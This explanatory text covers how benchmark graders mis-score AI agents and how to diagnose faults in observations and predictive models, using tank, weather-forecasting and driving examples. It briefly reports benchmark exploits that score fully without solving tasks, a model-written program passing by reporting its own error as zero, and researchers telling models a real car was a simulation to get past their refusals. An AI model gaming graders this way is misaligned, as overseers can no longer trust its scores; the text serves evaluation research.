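Known solutions test the grader only on results the investigators thought of. To learn how it grades the results systems actually produce, experts need to regrade a random sample, which should include passes as well as failures.

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma et al., 2026) regraded 150 runs that five public benchmarks had scored as failures. The benchmarks test agents that operate websites and desktop programs. Two language models from different companies labelled every run. Two groups of people then independently labelled 104 of them, including all 74 on which the language models had disagreed about the verdict or its cause.

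| Benchmark | Failures regraded | False failures | Broken tasks | Unclear | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 15.3% |

Overall, 15.3 percent of the failure verdicts were wrong, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 10.4 to 22.0. False failures made up 10.7 percent of all the failure verdicts. For example, WebArena's grader rejected an agent's correct list of five recommended books. The other 4.7 percent were broken tasks, which no agent could have completed. One asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data. A failure verdict on a broken task is true in the narrow sense that the agent did not finish, but it is not evidence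 against the agent. The samples from individual benchmarks are too small to rank the benchmarks.

Regraders need the original evidence. When Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots, the two language models changed 12 and 13 of their verdicts, and the false failures they detected fell from 14 to 8 and from 10 to 6. Even with the screenshots, the share of wrong verdicts among the 104 shared runs ranged from 7.7 to 20.2 percent, depending on the labeller. The shared runs were chosen to include the hardest cases, but the spread is still a good reason not to rely on one regrader.

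*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a far higher share of bad verdicts. The researchers ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol on 502 questions from four physics benchmarks, allowing up to five attempts per question on two of the benchmarks and one on the others. The grader accepted none of the model's answers on 250 questions. Physics doctoral students sorted each of these questions into one of three categories.

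| Category | Meaning | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark error | The question or the answer key is defective | 143 | 57.2% |
| Grader error | The question and key are sound and the answer is correct, but the grader rejects it | 95 | 38.0% |
| Model error | The question and key are sound and the answer is wrong | 12 | 4.8% |

"Model error" here means any wrong answer from the language model, not a fault in a predictive model. In one grader error, the grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6), although this equals the answer key's √6P/18. In one benchmark error, the key gave −√2 for a ratio of two quantities that can't be negative.

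Of the 238 benchmark and grader errors, the 95 grader errors are false failures by definition. The benchmark errors are not all false failures, because reviewers chose "benchmark error" whenever the question or key was defective, regardless of the quality of the answer. A question that leaves out necessary information, for example, may have no right answer.

Reviewers also saw a preliminary review written by an AI system, which may have swayed them. Two reviewers labelled 196 of the cases and agreed on 71 percent, and a third person settled the rest. In 34 of the 56 disagreements, both reviewers blamed the evaluator but disagreed about which part of it was at fault. In the other 22, they disagreed about whether the language model was at fault.

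### Looking for solutions that agree against the key

Once several systems have attempted a task, comparing their answers takes almost no effort. There are usually many ways to be wrong, so unrelated mistakes rarely match exactly. If independent solutions agree with each other but contradict the key, the task materials are worth checking. In a study by Liu and colleagues, three language models produced identical foreign-currency figures that differed from the reference, which included a scale factor that the specification never defined.

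But agreement does not prove that the key is wrong. In another of their cases, four solutions agreed on an area that differed from the reference, and the reference was right. The program that generated the task had repaired a self-intersecting polygon before measuring it, while the grading code had not. The evaluator did have a defect, but changing the key to the majority answer would have replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

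Different systems can also make the same mistake, and agreement among repeated attempts by one system is weaker evidence than agreement among several systems. Ansari and colleagues report that on one physics question, all four attempts by GPT-5.6-Sol correctly found the numbers 48, 16 and 128 but then added their reciprocals instead of the numbers themselves.

### Confirming each defect with a counterexample

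Reading a grader's code raises many suspicions, some of them mistaken. An investigator can settle each one by writing a submission that would expose the suspected defect and running the grader on it. To check for a false failure, the submission should be a correct solution that the grader would reject if the suspicion is right, and to check for a false pass, it should be a wrong solution that the grader would accept.

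Zhang and colleagues recorded how many suspected defects remained after each stage of checking the graders for Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional computer work. An AI auditor read the graders of 82 tasks, about 43,000 lines of code, and reported 723 suspected defects. A second AI agent tried to refute them, and 158 remained. The researchers ran counterexamples for 70 of these. They confirmed 36 defects and refuted 2, and one counterexample failed to run. The other 31 were inconclusive because the official solution did not earn full marks in the researchers' own setup, so a low score for the counterexample would have been uninformative. This is another reason to run the known correct solution first.

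They confirmed a defect in 27 of the 82 tasks. Including suspected defects that they had not checked by running code would have raised the number to 62. One grader gave full marks to a program that assigned every transaction to "unknown customer". Another passed a survival analysis in which random numbers had replaced the survival times.

Their counterexamples for the other benchmarks came mostly from damaging a correct solution slightly, for example by leaving out one step.

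| Benchmark | What it tests | Tasks tested | Defects confirmed by execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | Professional computer work | 82 | 27 accept a wrong solution or reject a correct one |
| τ²-bench | Customer service | 146 | 33 accept a nearly correct solution; on 24 more, doing nothing passes the main check |
| DeepSWE | Software engineering | 106 | 36 give full marks to a solution with a piece missing |
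| MCP-Atlas | Use of software tools | 500 | 72 change their verdict on identical input; 47 reject a correct paraphrase |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Command-line work | 33 | 6 accept a defective output |
| TB-Science 0.1 | Scientific workflows | 39 | 3 accept a defective output |

Most of these defects are false passes. The method is biased towards finding them, because testing a grader on damaged solutions can only show that it is too lenient. But on τ²-bench, Zhang and colleagues also made harmless changes to correct solutions, and the graders accepted them all. An agent that did nothing received full marks on 23 of the benchmark's tasks.

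### SWE-bench after repeated audits

Defects can survive several rounds of expert review. In SWE-bench, AI systems try to fix reported problems in real software, and hidden tests check each fix. Zhang and colleagues recount that in 2024, OpenAI published a screening in which 93 developers examined 1,699 of the benchmark's tasks. The developers flagged 61.1 percent for tests that might reject valid solutions, and OpenAI discarded 68.3 percent of the tasks for this or other reasons. The 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified came from the remainder. A year later, other researchers showed that 26 of the 500 still had tests that accepted wrong fixes.

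OpenAI returned to SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and audited 138 tasks that AI systems often failed. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) and The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4 percent of those tasks had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 tasks, so about 16 percent of the whole benchmark is faulty even if all the other tasks are sound. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, and concluded that the benchmark no longer usefully measured coding ability.

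SWE-bench Pro, a later benchmark with longer tasks, has gone through the same cycle of release, outside audit and repair. OpenAI was among the auditors, and the benchmark's publisher, Scale AI, issued a second version in September 2026.

This careful reading of tasks did not protect the benchmarks from a cruder problem. Their graders ran tests in an environment that the agent or its code could alter, then accepted the output without verifying it. Zhang and colleagues also recount that researchers built an exploit that scored 100 percent on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench without solving any task.

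### Correcting a score for a fallible grader

If investigators know a grader's sensitivity and specificity, they can estimate the true pass rate without regrading every result. *Sensitivity* is the share of correct results that the grader passes, and *specificity* is the share of wrong results that it fails.

The passes that a grader reports are a mixture of correct results that it passed and wrong results that it also passed:

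observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Suppose a grader passes 60 percent of results, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. The true rate of correct results is (0.60 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.55 / 0.85, or about 0.65. Out of 1,000 results, about 647 are correct, of which the grader passes 582 and wrongly fails 65. It also passes 18 of the 353 wrong results, for a total of 600 passes.

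The correction assumes that every verdict is a pass or a fail and that every task has a right answer, so broken tasks must be removed first. Sensitivity and specificity must add up to more than 1. If they add up to exactly 1, the grader is no better than chance and the formula divides by zero. A corrected rate below 0 or above 1 means that the sensitivity and specificity used do not fit the results.

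The rates are also estimates. If experts measured the sensitivity of 0.90 on 100 correct results, its 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 0.83 to 0.94, and the corrected rate could be from 0.62 to 0.71.

If experts regrade equal numbers of passes and failures, the sensitivity calculation needs to weight each group by its true share of the results. Suppose they regrade 100 of each from the example above and find 97 correct results among the passes and 16 among the failures. The weighted figures are 0.6 × 0.97 = 0.582 for passes and 0.4 × 0.16 = 0.064 for failures, so sensitivity is 0.582 / 0.646, or 0.90. Without weighting, it would be 97 / (97 + 16), or 0.86, which is too low because passes are more common than failures. The two weighted figures also add up to the true pass rate, 0.65, so the formula isn't needed here. It is useful when the same grader scores a new system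 whose results nobody has regraded.

The same arithmetic shows why the share of wrong verdicts varies so much between audits. Even with sensitivity fixed at 0.90 and specificity at 0.95, the share depends heavily on how good the system is.

| True pass rate | Observed pass rate | Failures that are false | Passes that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.22 | 3% | 18% |
| 0.50 | 0.475 | 10% | 5% |
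| 0.90 | 0.815 | 49% | 1% |

A strong system makes few mistakes, so the evaluator's mistakes make up a larger share of its recorded failures. This helps explain why Ansari and colleagues attributed 95 percent of rejections to the benchmark or grader, while Dong and colleagues found 15 percent of failure verdicts wrong. Checking the evaluator first therefore becomes more worthwhile as systems improve.

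### When the grader errs differently for different systems

The assumption most likely to fail is that the grader has the same sensitivity and specificity for every system. Suppose two systems both have a true pass rate of 0.65. System A writes its answers in the form the grader expects, so the grader's sensitivity is 0.95 for A but only 0.80 for B. Specificity is 0.95 for both. The observed pass rates are about 0.64 for A and 0.54 for B. Correcting both with the average sensitivity of 0.875 gives 0.71 and 0.59. The correction widens the gap from about 10 points to 12, although the true gap is zero.

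Something similar happened on PHYBench, whose grader compares the form of mathematical expressions and so can mark down correct answers written differently. Ansari and colleagues switched to a grader that recognised equivalent expressions and removed 13 flawed questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average rose from 46.5 to 89.9 percent, Claude Fable 5's from 39.5 to 87.6 and GPT-5.6-Sol's from 26.5 to 90.2, which eliminated the 20-point gap between Gemini and GPT-5.6-Sol. Removing the 13 questions favoured GPT-5.6-Sol, because the auditors had picked them from its failures, but this alone could have raised its score only to about 30 percent.

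Language models used as graders may favour models from their own family. *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke et al., 2026) used a GPT-5.6 Sol agent to grade research projects by other AI agents, then regraded some of them with Claude Opus 5.5. The two graders agreed on whether almost all of GPT-6 Astra's projects passed, but Opus 5.5 was more lenient with projects from its own model family. The remedy in all such cases is to measure the evaluator's sensitivity and specificity separately for each system it evaluates.

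### Why false passes are harder to find

Liu and colleagues logged 24 false failures and only 2 false passes among their 28 defects. Zhang and colleagues, who searched for wrong solutions that graders accept, found mostly false passes. The difference probably comes more from where they looked than from the graders. People question failures, especially if they built the system, but few investigate a pass because it looks like good news.

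When the system is fairly good, random sampling is also less likely to find false passes than false failures. In the worked example, 16 percent of failures and 3 percent of passes are wrong. The chance of finding no errors is less than 1 percent in a random sample of 30 failures, but about 41 percent in a sample of 30 passes. The usual controls, a reference solution and an empty submission, don't help much either, because neither tests whether the evaluator accepts shortcuts.

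One of the two false passes that Liu and colleagues found was on a task to write a program that simulates fluid flow, which normally requires dividing space into a grid and solving equations across it. A language model had written a 134-line program with no grid. The program evaluated formulas printed in the specification and simply reported an error of zero on one of the checks. It passed every test after the researchers renamed one of its outputs and changed nothing else.

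The grader accepted a figure that the program reported about itself, without checking it. The safeguard is to recalculate such figures from the submitted work, as the same benchmark already did in a task on laying out circuits. The discovery led Liu and colleagues to withdraw an earlier claim that passing the task showed an ability to solve the equations. The strongest models had written real solvers, but a program could pass without one.

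The other false pass came from a rounding rule. The grader gave full marks if at least 90 percent of cases passed, which allowed one of the 13 circuit designs to be wrong. Such a tolerance is reasonable for numerical accuracy, but here the failed case was a mathematical proof that the circuit did not do what it should.

### What happens when auditors look only at failures

An audit that examines only failures can only raise a score. In the worked example, correcting the 65 false failures but not the 18 false passes would give a pass rate of 0.665 instead of the true 0.647. This error is small, but it would be serious with a more lenient grader. If the grader had a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70, an observed pass rate of 0.60 would correspond to a true rate of 0.50. Correcting only the false failures would raise the score to 0.65, which is further from the true rate than the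 original 0.60.

Removing flawed questions has the same effect if auditors look for them only among the failures. In the audit by Ansari and colleagues of the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level academic questions, the grader accepted a model's answers to 104 of 202 questions, or 51 percent. Reviewers examined only the other 98 and removed 86 as defective, so flawed questions that the model had happened to get "right" stayed in the test. The same 104 acceptances would be 90 percent of the remaining 116 questions, with no new correct answers. When the researchers ran the model again on those 116 questions, its average score was 78.7 percent, up from 47.3 percent on the full set.

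Defective questions can be common in a benchmark. Experts reviewed all 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark, which covers condensed matter theory, regardless of what the model had answered, and found 30 of them defective. Before the review, GPT-5.6-Sol had averaged 61 percent, or about 30 questions marked correct. Since only 20 questions were sound, the grader must have accepted answers to at least 10 defective ones.

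Ansari and colleagues' broader finding that the benchmarks understate what these models can do does not depend on removing questions. On CMT-Benchmark, they repaired 29 of the 30 defective questions and dropped only one, and GPT-5.6-Sol's score still rose to 87.2 percent. The experts say their repairs did not make the physics easier, though this is partly a matter of judgement. The size of the increase on the other benchmarks is less certain. A fairer comparison would apply the same review to accepted and rejected answers and report both scores on the same questions.

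After correcting an evaluator, the team has to decide what to run again. Liu and colleagues rescore the saved results if only the grader has changed. If the specification now contains more information, they run the agents again, because the earlier attempts were at a different task. The failures that remain are worth tracing further back. In the audit by Dong and colleagues, 122 of the original 150 failures remained.

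## Checking the observations

After confirming that the outcome was bad, the investigator can check whether the system had an accurate picture of the situation. This check comes before those of the predictive model and the policy because both depend on the system's observations.

### Testing a residual

Gauges are noisy and forecasts are imperfect, so a residual is almost never exactly zero. The investigator has to decide how large is too large. Tandeo, Ailliot and colleagues (2018), in *A Review of Innovation-Based Methods*, a survey of techniques from weather forecasting and related sciences, give the basic rule. If the forecast and the measurement are both unbiased and their errors are independent, the variance of the residual is the sum of their two variances. (Variance is the square of the standard deviation, which is the typical size of an error.)

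Suppose the tank's forecast has a variance of 4 and its gauge a variance of 5, in square centimetres. The residual then has a variance of 9, or a standard deviation of 3 cm. For a residual of 10 cm, the test is

residual² / (prediction variance + sensor variance) = 100 / 9 = 11.1

If nothing is wrong and the errors follow a normal distribution, this value stays below 3.84 (1.96 squared) in 95 percent of hours, because 95 percent of normally distributed values lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the average. A value of 11.1 or more would occur by chance in less than one hour in a thousand, so something is almost certainly wrong. The test does not show what, since a forecast 10 cm too low and a gauge reading 10 cm too high give the same result.

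An hourly test at this threshold also raises a false alarm about once every 20 hours. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more faults, and the current one already detects a small, steady bias of 3 cm in only about 17 percent of hours. The mean of 16 hourly residuals has a standard deviation of only 0.75 cm, so testing the mean would detect the same bias about 98 percent of the time, as long as the errors in different hours are independent.

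An alarm can also occur because someone assumed too small a variance. If the forecast's true variance were 40, the test value would be 100 / 45 = 2.2, which is unremarkable. Such a mistake can be hard to notice from the estimates alone. Tandeo and colleagues simulated a slowly changing quantity and estimated it by combining forecasts with noisy measurements. When they assumed the correct variances, their 95 percent intervals contained the true value 95 percent of the time. When they made both variances too small in the same proportion, the estimates did not change, but the intervals contained the true value only 36 percent of the time.

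### Locating the fault with a second gauge

A second gauge lets us compare three values in pairs. In the table, 1 means the residual between two values exceeds its threshold, and 0 means it does not.

| Source of the fault | Gauge A against model | Gauge B against model | Gauge A against gauge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauge A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Gauge B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Predictive model | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Engineers call each row a *fault signature*. Suppose the forecast is 85, gauge A reads 95 and gauge B reads 85. The test values are 100/9 = 11.1 for A against the model, 0 for B against the model, and 100/10 = 10 for A against B, since each gauge has a variance of 5. The pattern is 1, 0, 1, so the fault is in gauge A. The jet engine that Merrill describes works on the same principle.

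The method can identify only one fault at a time. The third residual is the first minus the second, so the three comparisons provide only two independent pieces of information. If gauge A reads 10 too high and gauge B reads 20 too high, all three tests raise an alarm, which suggests more than one fault but doesn't show where they are. Two equal faults are more misleading. If both gauges read 10 too high, perhaps because a technician calibrated them against the same bad reference, the pattern is 1, 1, 0, which wrongly points to the predictive model as the source of the error.

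Small faults can leave an incomplete pattern. If the forecast is 85, A reads 92 and B reads 87, the test values are 5.4, 0.4 and 2.5. Only the first exceeds 3.84, and the pattern 1, 0, 0 matches no row. An investigator should collect more readings before deciding, especially since running three tests raises the chance of at least one false alarm to about 12 percent an hour.

### Why a shared gauge hides its own bias

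In the tank's original observation error, the controller's sensor was faulty but the evaluator's gauge was accurate, so the difference appeared in the residual. Many systems use one gauge for both control and evaluation. Suppose that gauge reads 10 cm too low. The water starts at 80 cm and the gauge reads 70, so the controller forecasts 85 and leaves the pump off. The water rises to 95, and the gauge reads 85. The residual is zero and the evaluator records a pass, although the water is 5 cm over the limit.

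If b is the gauge's bias, then

residual = (true final level + b) − (true starting level + b + predicted rise) = actual rise − predicted rise

The bias cancels out every hour, so a longer log won't reveal it. The residual reflects only errors in the change in level. For example, a gauge that reads 10 percent too low would show 72 at the start and 85.5 at the end, a rise of 13.5 instead of 15, and leave a residual of −1.5. To find a constant bias, someone has to compare the gauge with something outside the loop, such as a measuring rod, an overflow pipe at a known height or an empty tank.

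The same dependence can make the fault signatures point to the wrong gauge, because they are reliable only when the forecast starts from a correct level. Suppose gauge A supplies that level, and partway through an hour it begins to read 10 cm too high. The forecast for that hour started from a good reading, so A disagrees with both the forecast and B, and the pattern 1, 0, 1 correctly identifies A. The next forecast starts from A's biased reading. Now A and the forecast agree but B differs from both, which gives 0, 1, 1, the signature of a fault in B. An engineer who looks only at the latest alarm will replace the wrong gauge, so the log should keep the pattern from the hour when the fault began.

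### How weather forecasters separate the two errors

Weather forecasters face this problem on a much larger scale. They use *data assimilation*, which combines a forecast with new measurements to estimate the current state of the atmosphere, and they need to know how much to trust each. If the residuals, the differences between measurements and forecast, have a variance of 9, forecast error could contribute 4 and measurement error 5, or 6 and 3. Tandeo and colleagues explain that forecasters can separate the two contributions by using successive residuals, but not from the current residuals alone.

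After each measurement, the system moves its estimate part of the way from the forecast towards the reading. This fraction, the *gain*, is the assumed prediction variance divided by the sum of the assumed prediction and gauge variances, which is 4/9 for the tank. If the forecasts are worse than assumed, the correction is too small, and some of the error remains in the next residual with the same sign. If the gauge is noisier than assumed, the correction is too large, so the estimate follows the noise and the next residual tends to have the opposite sign.

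In the tank, an error in the starting level carries over unchanged to the end of the hour. The covariance of successive residuals, which is the average of their products, is then

covariance = true prediction variance − gain × total variance

| True prediction variance | True sensor variance | Total | Covariance with a gain of 4/9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 9 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 9 | −1 |

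The total is the same in every row, but the covariance differs. A covariance of 2 corresponds to a correlation of only 0.22, which the engineer would need about 80 hourly residuals to distinguish from chance. The method therefore suits a system that runs for months and can't explain a single bad afternoon.

It also assumes that both kinds of error average to zero, that errors at different times are unrelated, and that prediction errors are unrelated to measurement errors. Tandeo and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions are often unrealistic and that biases are a recurring problem. If the predictive model makes a similar mistake hour after hour, successive residuals will be correlated even when the assumed variances are right.

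Some methods therefore try to estimate persistent model errors directly. A common technique called 4D-Var adjusts the starting state of a forecast until the forecast fits the observations over several hours. The original version assumes that the predictive model is perfect during that period. *Online model error correction with neural networks in the incremental 4D-Var framework* (2022) describes a "weak-constraint" version, which adds a term for model error. The basic form of this version assumes that model errors are independent of one another and of the error in the initial forecast. The version used at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) treats the model error as constant throughout each period.

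*Exploring the structure of time-correlated model errors* (Bonavita, 2021) notes that estimating a systematic model error requires a rule for how the error changes over time and observations that are unbiased or already corrected for bias. ECMWF's rule was to carry the estimate unchanged from one 12-hour period to the next. It applied this rule only in the stratosphere, where model errors change slowly and extend over wide areas.

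Lower in the atmosphere, Bonavita found errors that followed a daily cycle. Over most of Africa, for example, the average correction to surface pressure changed sign between the midnight and midday analyses. In such a region, a correction carried over from the previous 12 hours would push the forecast the wrong way.

The method's more basic limitation is that it needs unbiased observations. If the observations are biased, the method can "correct" a sound predictive model to match them, as retraining on a bad gauge did in the tank example. The engineer needs some independent evidence that the measurements are right before using an algorithm to divide the blame.

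### What reached the language model

In an agent built on a language model, the observation is the text and images in the model's context, or input, at that step. An investigator needs to distinguish missing or false input from correct input that the model misread. The first part of the check is mechanical. The investigator identifies the facts that the decision required, looks for them in the saved input, and compares them with an independent record.

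| What the saved input contains | Likely fault | Where to look for a repair |
|---|---|---|
| The fact is absent | Missing input | The search, the tool or the software that shortens the context |
| The fact is there but was never true | False input | The database or tool that supplied it |
| The fact was true earlier but has changed | Stale input | The delay between observing and acting |
| The fact is there and true | A misreading, or a fault later in the pipeline | The format and length of the input, then the prediction and the choice |

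The Claude Code bug that deleted the agent's earlier reasoning belongs in the first row, and the database that listed a school as a military site belongs in the second.

Missing input harms a decision only when the decision depends on it. In the study of fast decision systems introduced earlier, Li and colleagues removed the history of actions and observations from some test states. The accuracy of JEV, a commercial system, fell from 87.2 to 13.7 percent in household tasks that required remembering where an object was. It fell only from 73.3 to 70.1 percent in a grid world where the current view showed most of what the system needed.

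The last row of the table is the hardest to check. An investigator can see from a log that a fact was in the input, but has to question the model to find out whether it registered the fact.

### When the facts are right and the action is wrong

Each test state in the study by Li and colleagues has one of four outcomes, depending on whether the system answered every factual question correctly and whether it chose a right action. The table gives the percentage of states with each outcome for JEV, for the open-weight language model Gemma-4-31B (the most accurate of the fast systems), and for the reasoning model GPT-6.1 Sol. The last column gives the researchers' warnings.

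| Outcome | JEV | Gemma | GPT-6.1 Sol | What the outcome does not establish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All facts right, action right | 66.0 | 73.5 | 84.4 | That the system understood every relevant fact |
| All facts right, action wrong | 17.3 | 15.3 | 9.9 | That the fault was purely in the choice |
| A fact wrong, action right | 10.4 | 7.6 | 4.0 | That the system took a shortcut, or that the fact mattered |
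| A fact wrong, action wrong | 6.4 | 3.6 | 1.7 | That the misreading caused the wrong action |

As reported earlier, the six most accurate systems had every measured fact right in 73 to 85 percent of their errors. GPT-6.1 Sol had the highest share, and the other five, all fast systems, ranged from 73 to 81 percent.

These shares are easy to misinterpret because a system that reads almost every state correctly will make most of its errors in those states, whatever causes them. Gemma had every fact right in 88.8 percent of states. If misreading made no difference to its actions, about 88.8 percent of its errors would have occurred in those states, but the actual share was 80.9 percent. Gemma chose wrongly in about 32 percent of the states it misread, nearly twice the rate of about 17 percent in the states it read correctly, but it misread only 11.2 percent of states.

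A rough calculation suggests that better reading would help modestly. If Gemma had done as well in the states it misread as in the others, its overall error rate would have fallen from 18.9 to 17.2 percent, and JEV's would have fallen from 23.7 to 20.8 percent. The misread states may have been harder for other reasons, but a direct experiment also found a modest effect. On a sample of 2,783 states, Li and colleagues gave the systems the correct answers to the factual questions before asking for an action. Accuracy rose by 3.7 points for Gemma and 4.0 for JEV, but listing the questions without the answers was enough to produce nearly half of each gain.

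Whether the remaining errors lie in the choice of action depends on whether the questions were sufficient. They are sufficient if, for each set of correct answers, at least one action is right in every state with those answers. Checking this requires comparing all the states that share the same answers together, not just in pairs. Suppose three states have identical answers, and the right actions are "open" or "wait" in the first, "wait" or "take" in the second, and "take" or "open" in the third. Every pair of states has a right action in common, but no action is right in all three, so a system that knew only the answers would sometimes have to fail. Finding no such conflict in a sample of natural data does not prove that the questions are sufficient.

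In the study's 1,200 artificial states, the questions were sufficient by design. Each history established eight facts. The system had to go through four rules in order and apply the first one whose condition held, or take a default action if none did. The rules depended on only four of the facts. JEV chose correctly every time when it received just the facts, but only 79.1 percent of the time when it received the history. Adding a summary of the relevant facts to the history raised its accuracy to 97.4 percent, while adding a summary of the irrelevant facts instead lowered it to 75.1 percent. A summary made from JEV's own earlier answers worked almost as well as the correct one, at 96.8 percent.

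JEV could evidently read the facts but made mistakes in using them. In its 251 errors on the full history, it applied a later rule when an earlier one also held 125 times, acted on an irrelevant fact 103 times, and fell back on the default 23 times. GPT-6.1 Sol also chose perfectly from the facts alone and scored 92.8 percent from the history, but its errors mostly involved misreading the facts. It had all four relevant facts right in only 26 of its 86 errors. Its own answers about the facts did not help, because they repeated the misreadings. To improve both systems on this task, an engineer would have to work on how JEV chooses and how GPT-6.1 Sol reads the history.

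The factual questions need a correct answer key. In 303 household records, the key gave the wrong location because two pieces of furniture shared a position in the simulator. The four strong systems that the researchers audited nearly always gave the location stated in the text, which the study counted as a misreading. Excluding the affected records raised JEV's share of household errors made after a correct reading from 66 to 71 percent. The key for actions was sometimes too strict. Depending on the system and simulator, 5 to 42 percent of the actions marked wrong were as good as the official ones.

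Li and colleagues also note that answering a question about a fact correctly does not prove that the system used the fact when it chose its action. In one experiment, they changed a single field in a customer's record so that company policy required a different action. Four of the stronger systems answered every factual question about the edited records correctly but changed their action in only 22 to 57 percent of the matched cases.

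The study's other main limitation is that it tested single decisions on saved histories, so the systems never had to respond to the results of their actions, such as an unexpected view of the next corner.

### A driving test with more misreading

A test with a real car produced a very different balance of errors. *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) had four general-purpose AI models drive a Toyota Corolla through a 127-metre course marked with cones, while a safety driver kept a foot over the brake. The models received camera images and sent steering and speed commands. The car could keep moving while a model worked out its next command.

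Only one of the 11 attempts, GPT-6 Astra's second, reached the finish. Eight ended at the first turn, where the cameras showed both lines of cones but the models misjudged which side of a diagonal line the lane was on. The other two attempts reached 49 and 45 percent of the course. In those, the models read the scene roughly correctly but committed too early to a speed or a turn.

Claude Fable 5.1's attempts are the best evidence that how a model read the lane mattered. In its first two attempts, it drove on the wrong side of the line and reached 9 and 10 percent of the course. Before its third, it decided to keep the line on its left, and it reached 45 percent. Some of the gain may have come from practice with the controls. GPT-5.6 Sol also revised its reading, after deciding that it had been wrong to identify the boundary by the colour of the cones. Its new description of the lane was correct,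 but it then sent two commands to drive straight ahead and failed to get round the corner, stopping at 6 percent as before.

The two studies' results don't contradict each other, because most of the states in the earlier study described the situation in text, whereas the drivers had to judge a three-dimensional scene from images. Every attempt also met the same line of cones first, and a mistake there ended the attempt, so one confusing feature could produce eight failures before the course tested the models' later decisions. Each model had only one independent trial, since its attempts were all in a single conversation.

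The evidence for the cause is also weaker. Ramabadran and colleagues relied partly on the reasons the models gave for their commands and on the models' reflections after each failure, and did not ask separate factual questions. Such explanations may not reflect how a model reached its decision. The team has released its recordings, so other researchers could show the models the saved images and ask which side the lane is on.

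Some of the images were also out of date. Astra's car typically travelled about 4 metres between the camera taking a picture and the car accepting a command based on it. A model can read such a picture correctly and still be wrong about where the car is. An early version of the control software tried to compensate for the delay without reporting it. The final version reports the age of each image, which helps the model and lets an investigator tell a stale observation from a misread one.

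Even then, one failure can have several causes. The car's steering responded slowly, and its turning radius was about 16 metres at the steering angles it typically reached. A late reading could therefore leave too little room for a correct turn. Ramabadran and colleagues say many of the failures fit more than one category.

### Random errors and falsified observations

All of these checks treat observation errors as accidents. If the errors are random and their statistics are stable, engineers can often design a system to tolerate them. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this for missed detections and measurement noise. It gives each a probability model, then derives a controller that keeps the average squared driving error within a limit. The paper demonstrates the method on adaptive cruise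 control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead.

Someone who falsifies observations can choose errors that break these assumptions. In *SoK*, a survey of deliberate interference with autonomous vehicles' sensors, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) note that injected errors can be precisely targeted, sustained over time and too small to distinguish from ordinary faults. Random noise rarely has all three properties.

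The tank shows why an ordinary residual test is a poor defence against falsified readings. Suppose each forecast starts from the last reported level, and someone falsifies the gauge so that it always reports 1 cm less than the forecast. The test value is 1/9, or 0.11, far below the threshold of 3.84. After a day, the reported level is 24 cm too low, and even the average of the 24 residuals is within its normal range. A second gauge would expose the difference if its readings came by a separate route, but someone who could alter both gauges could make them agree and hide the error.

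Random errors and falsified readings need different responses. For random errors, it makes sense to average more readings, add another sensor or adjust the controller. For falsified readings, the priority is to find and close the route the false data came in by. Until that is done, investigators should distrust all other data from that route and take new measurements by a different one. They should also keep the false readings as evidence but exclude them from any training data. Teaching a system to tolerate one pattern of false readings does little good if the person responsible can switch to another.

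Zhang, Luo and colleagues stress that a false reading causes harm only if it survives being combined with data from other sensors and the processing that follows. An investigator who has proved tampering therefore still needs to trace the false reading through the pipeline and check that it changed the system's action.

A system can sometimes use other information to detect a falsehood in time. While developing their driving test, Ramabadran and colleagues found that some models refused to control a real car, so they tried telling the models that it was a simulation. Some models began to drive, then concluded from the camera images that the car was real. The team did not use this approach in the final test.

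## Checking the predictive model

After verifying the observations, an investigator reruns the predictive model on the true situation and the action the system actually took. In case a of the tank, the rerun starts from 80 instead of the sensor's 70 and correctly forecasts 95, so the error did not come from the predictive model. In case b, the rerun forecasts 85 again, so the whole 10 cm gap is model error.

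If the forecasts are probabilities, the test has to cover many cases. For example, 50 storms after 1,000 forecasts of a 1 percent chance would show that the forecasts were wrong.

### One step ahead, then the whole horizon

The investigator should first test the predictive model one step ahead. Each forecast then starts from a verified situation, so errors don't carry over, and the investigator can see where the model goes wrong. But many systems plan further ahead by using each forecast as the starting point for the next. The investigator should also run the model over the full planning horizon, giving it only the true starting situation and the actions the system took.

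A model that predicts accurately one step ahead can still be inaccurate over the full forecast horizon. Suppose a forecast adds an error of 1 cm every hour, always in the same direction. The total error after ten hours depends on whether the earlier errors grow, shrink or stay the same.

| Effect of each hour on existing errors | Error added per hour | Error after 10 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinks them by 20% | 1 cm | 4.5 cm |
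| Leaves them unchanged | 1 cm | 10 cm |
| Enlarges them by 20% | 1 cm | 26 cm |

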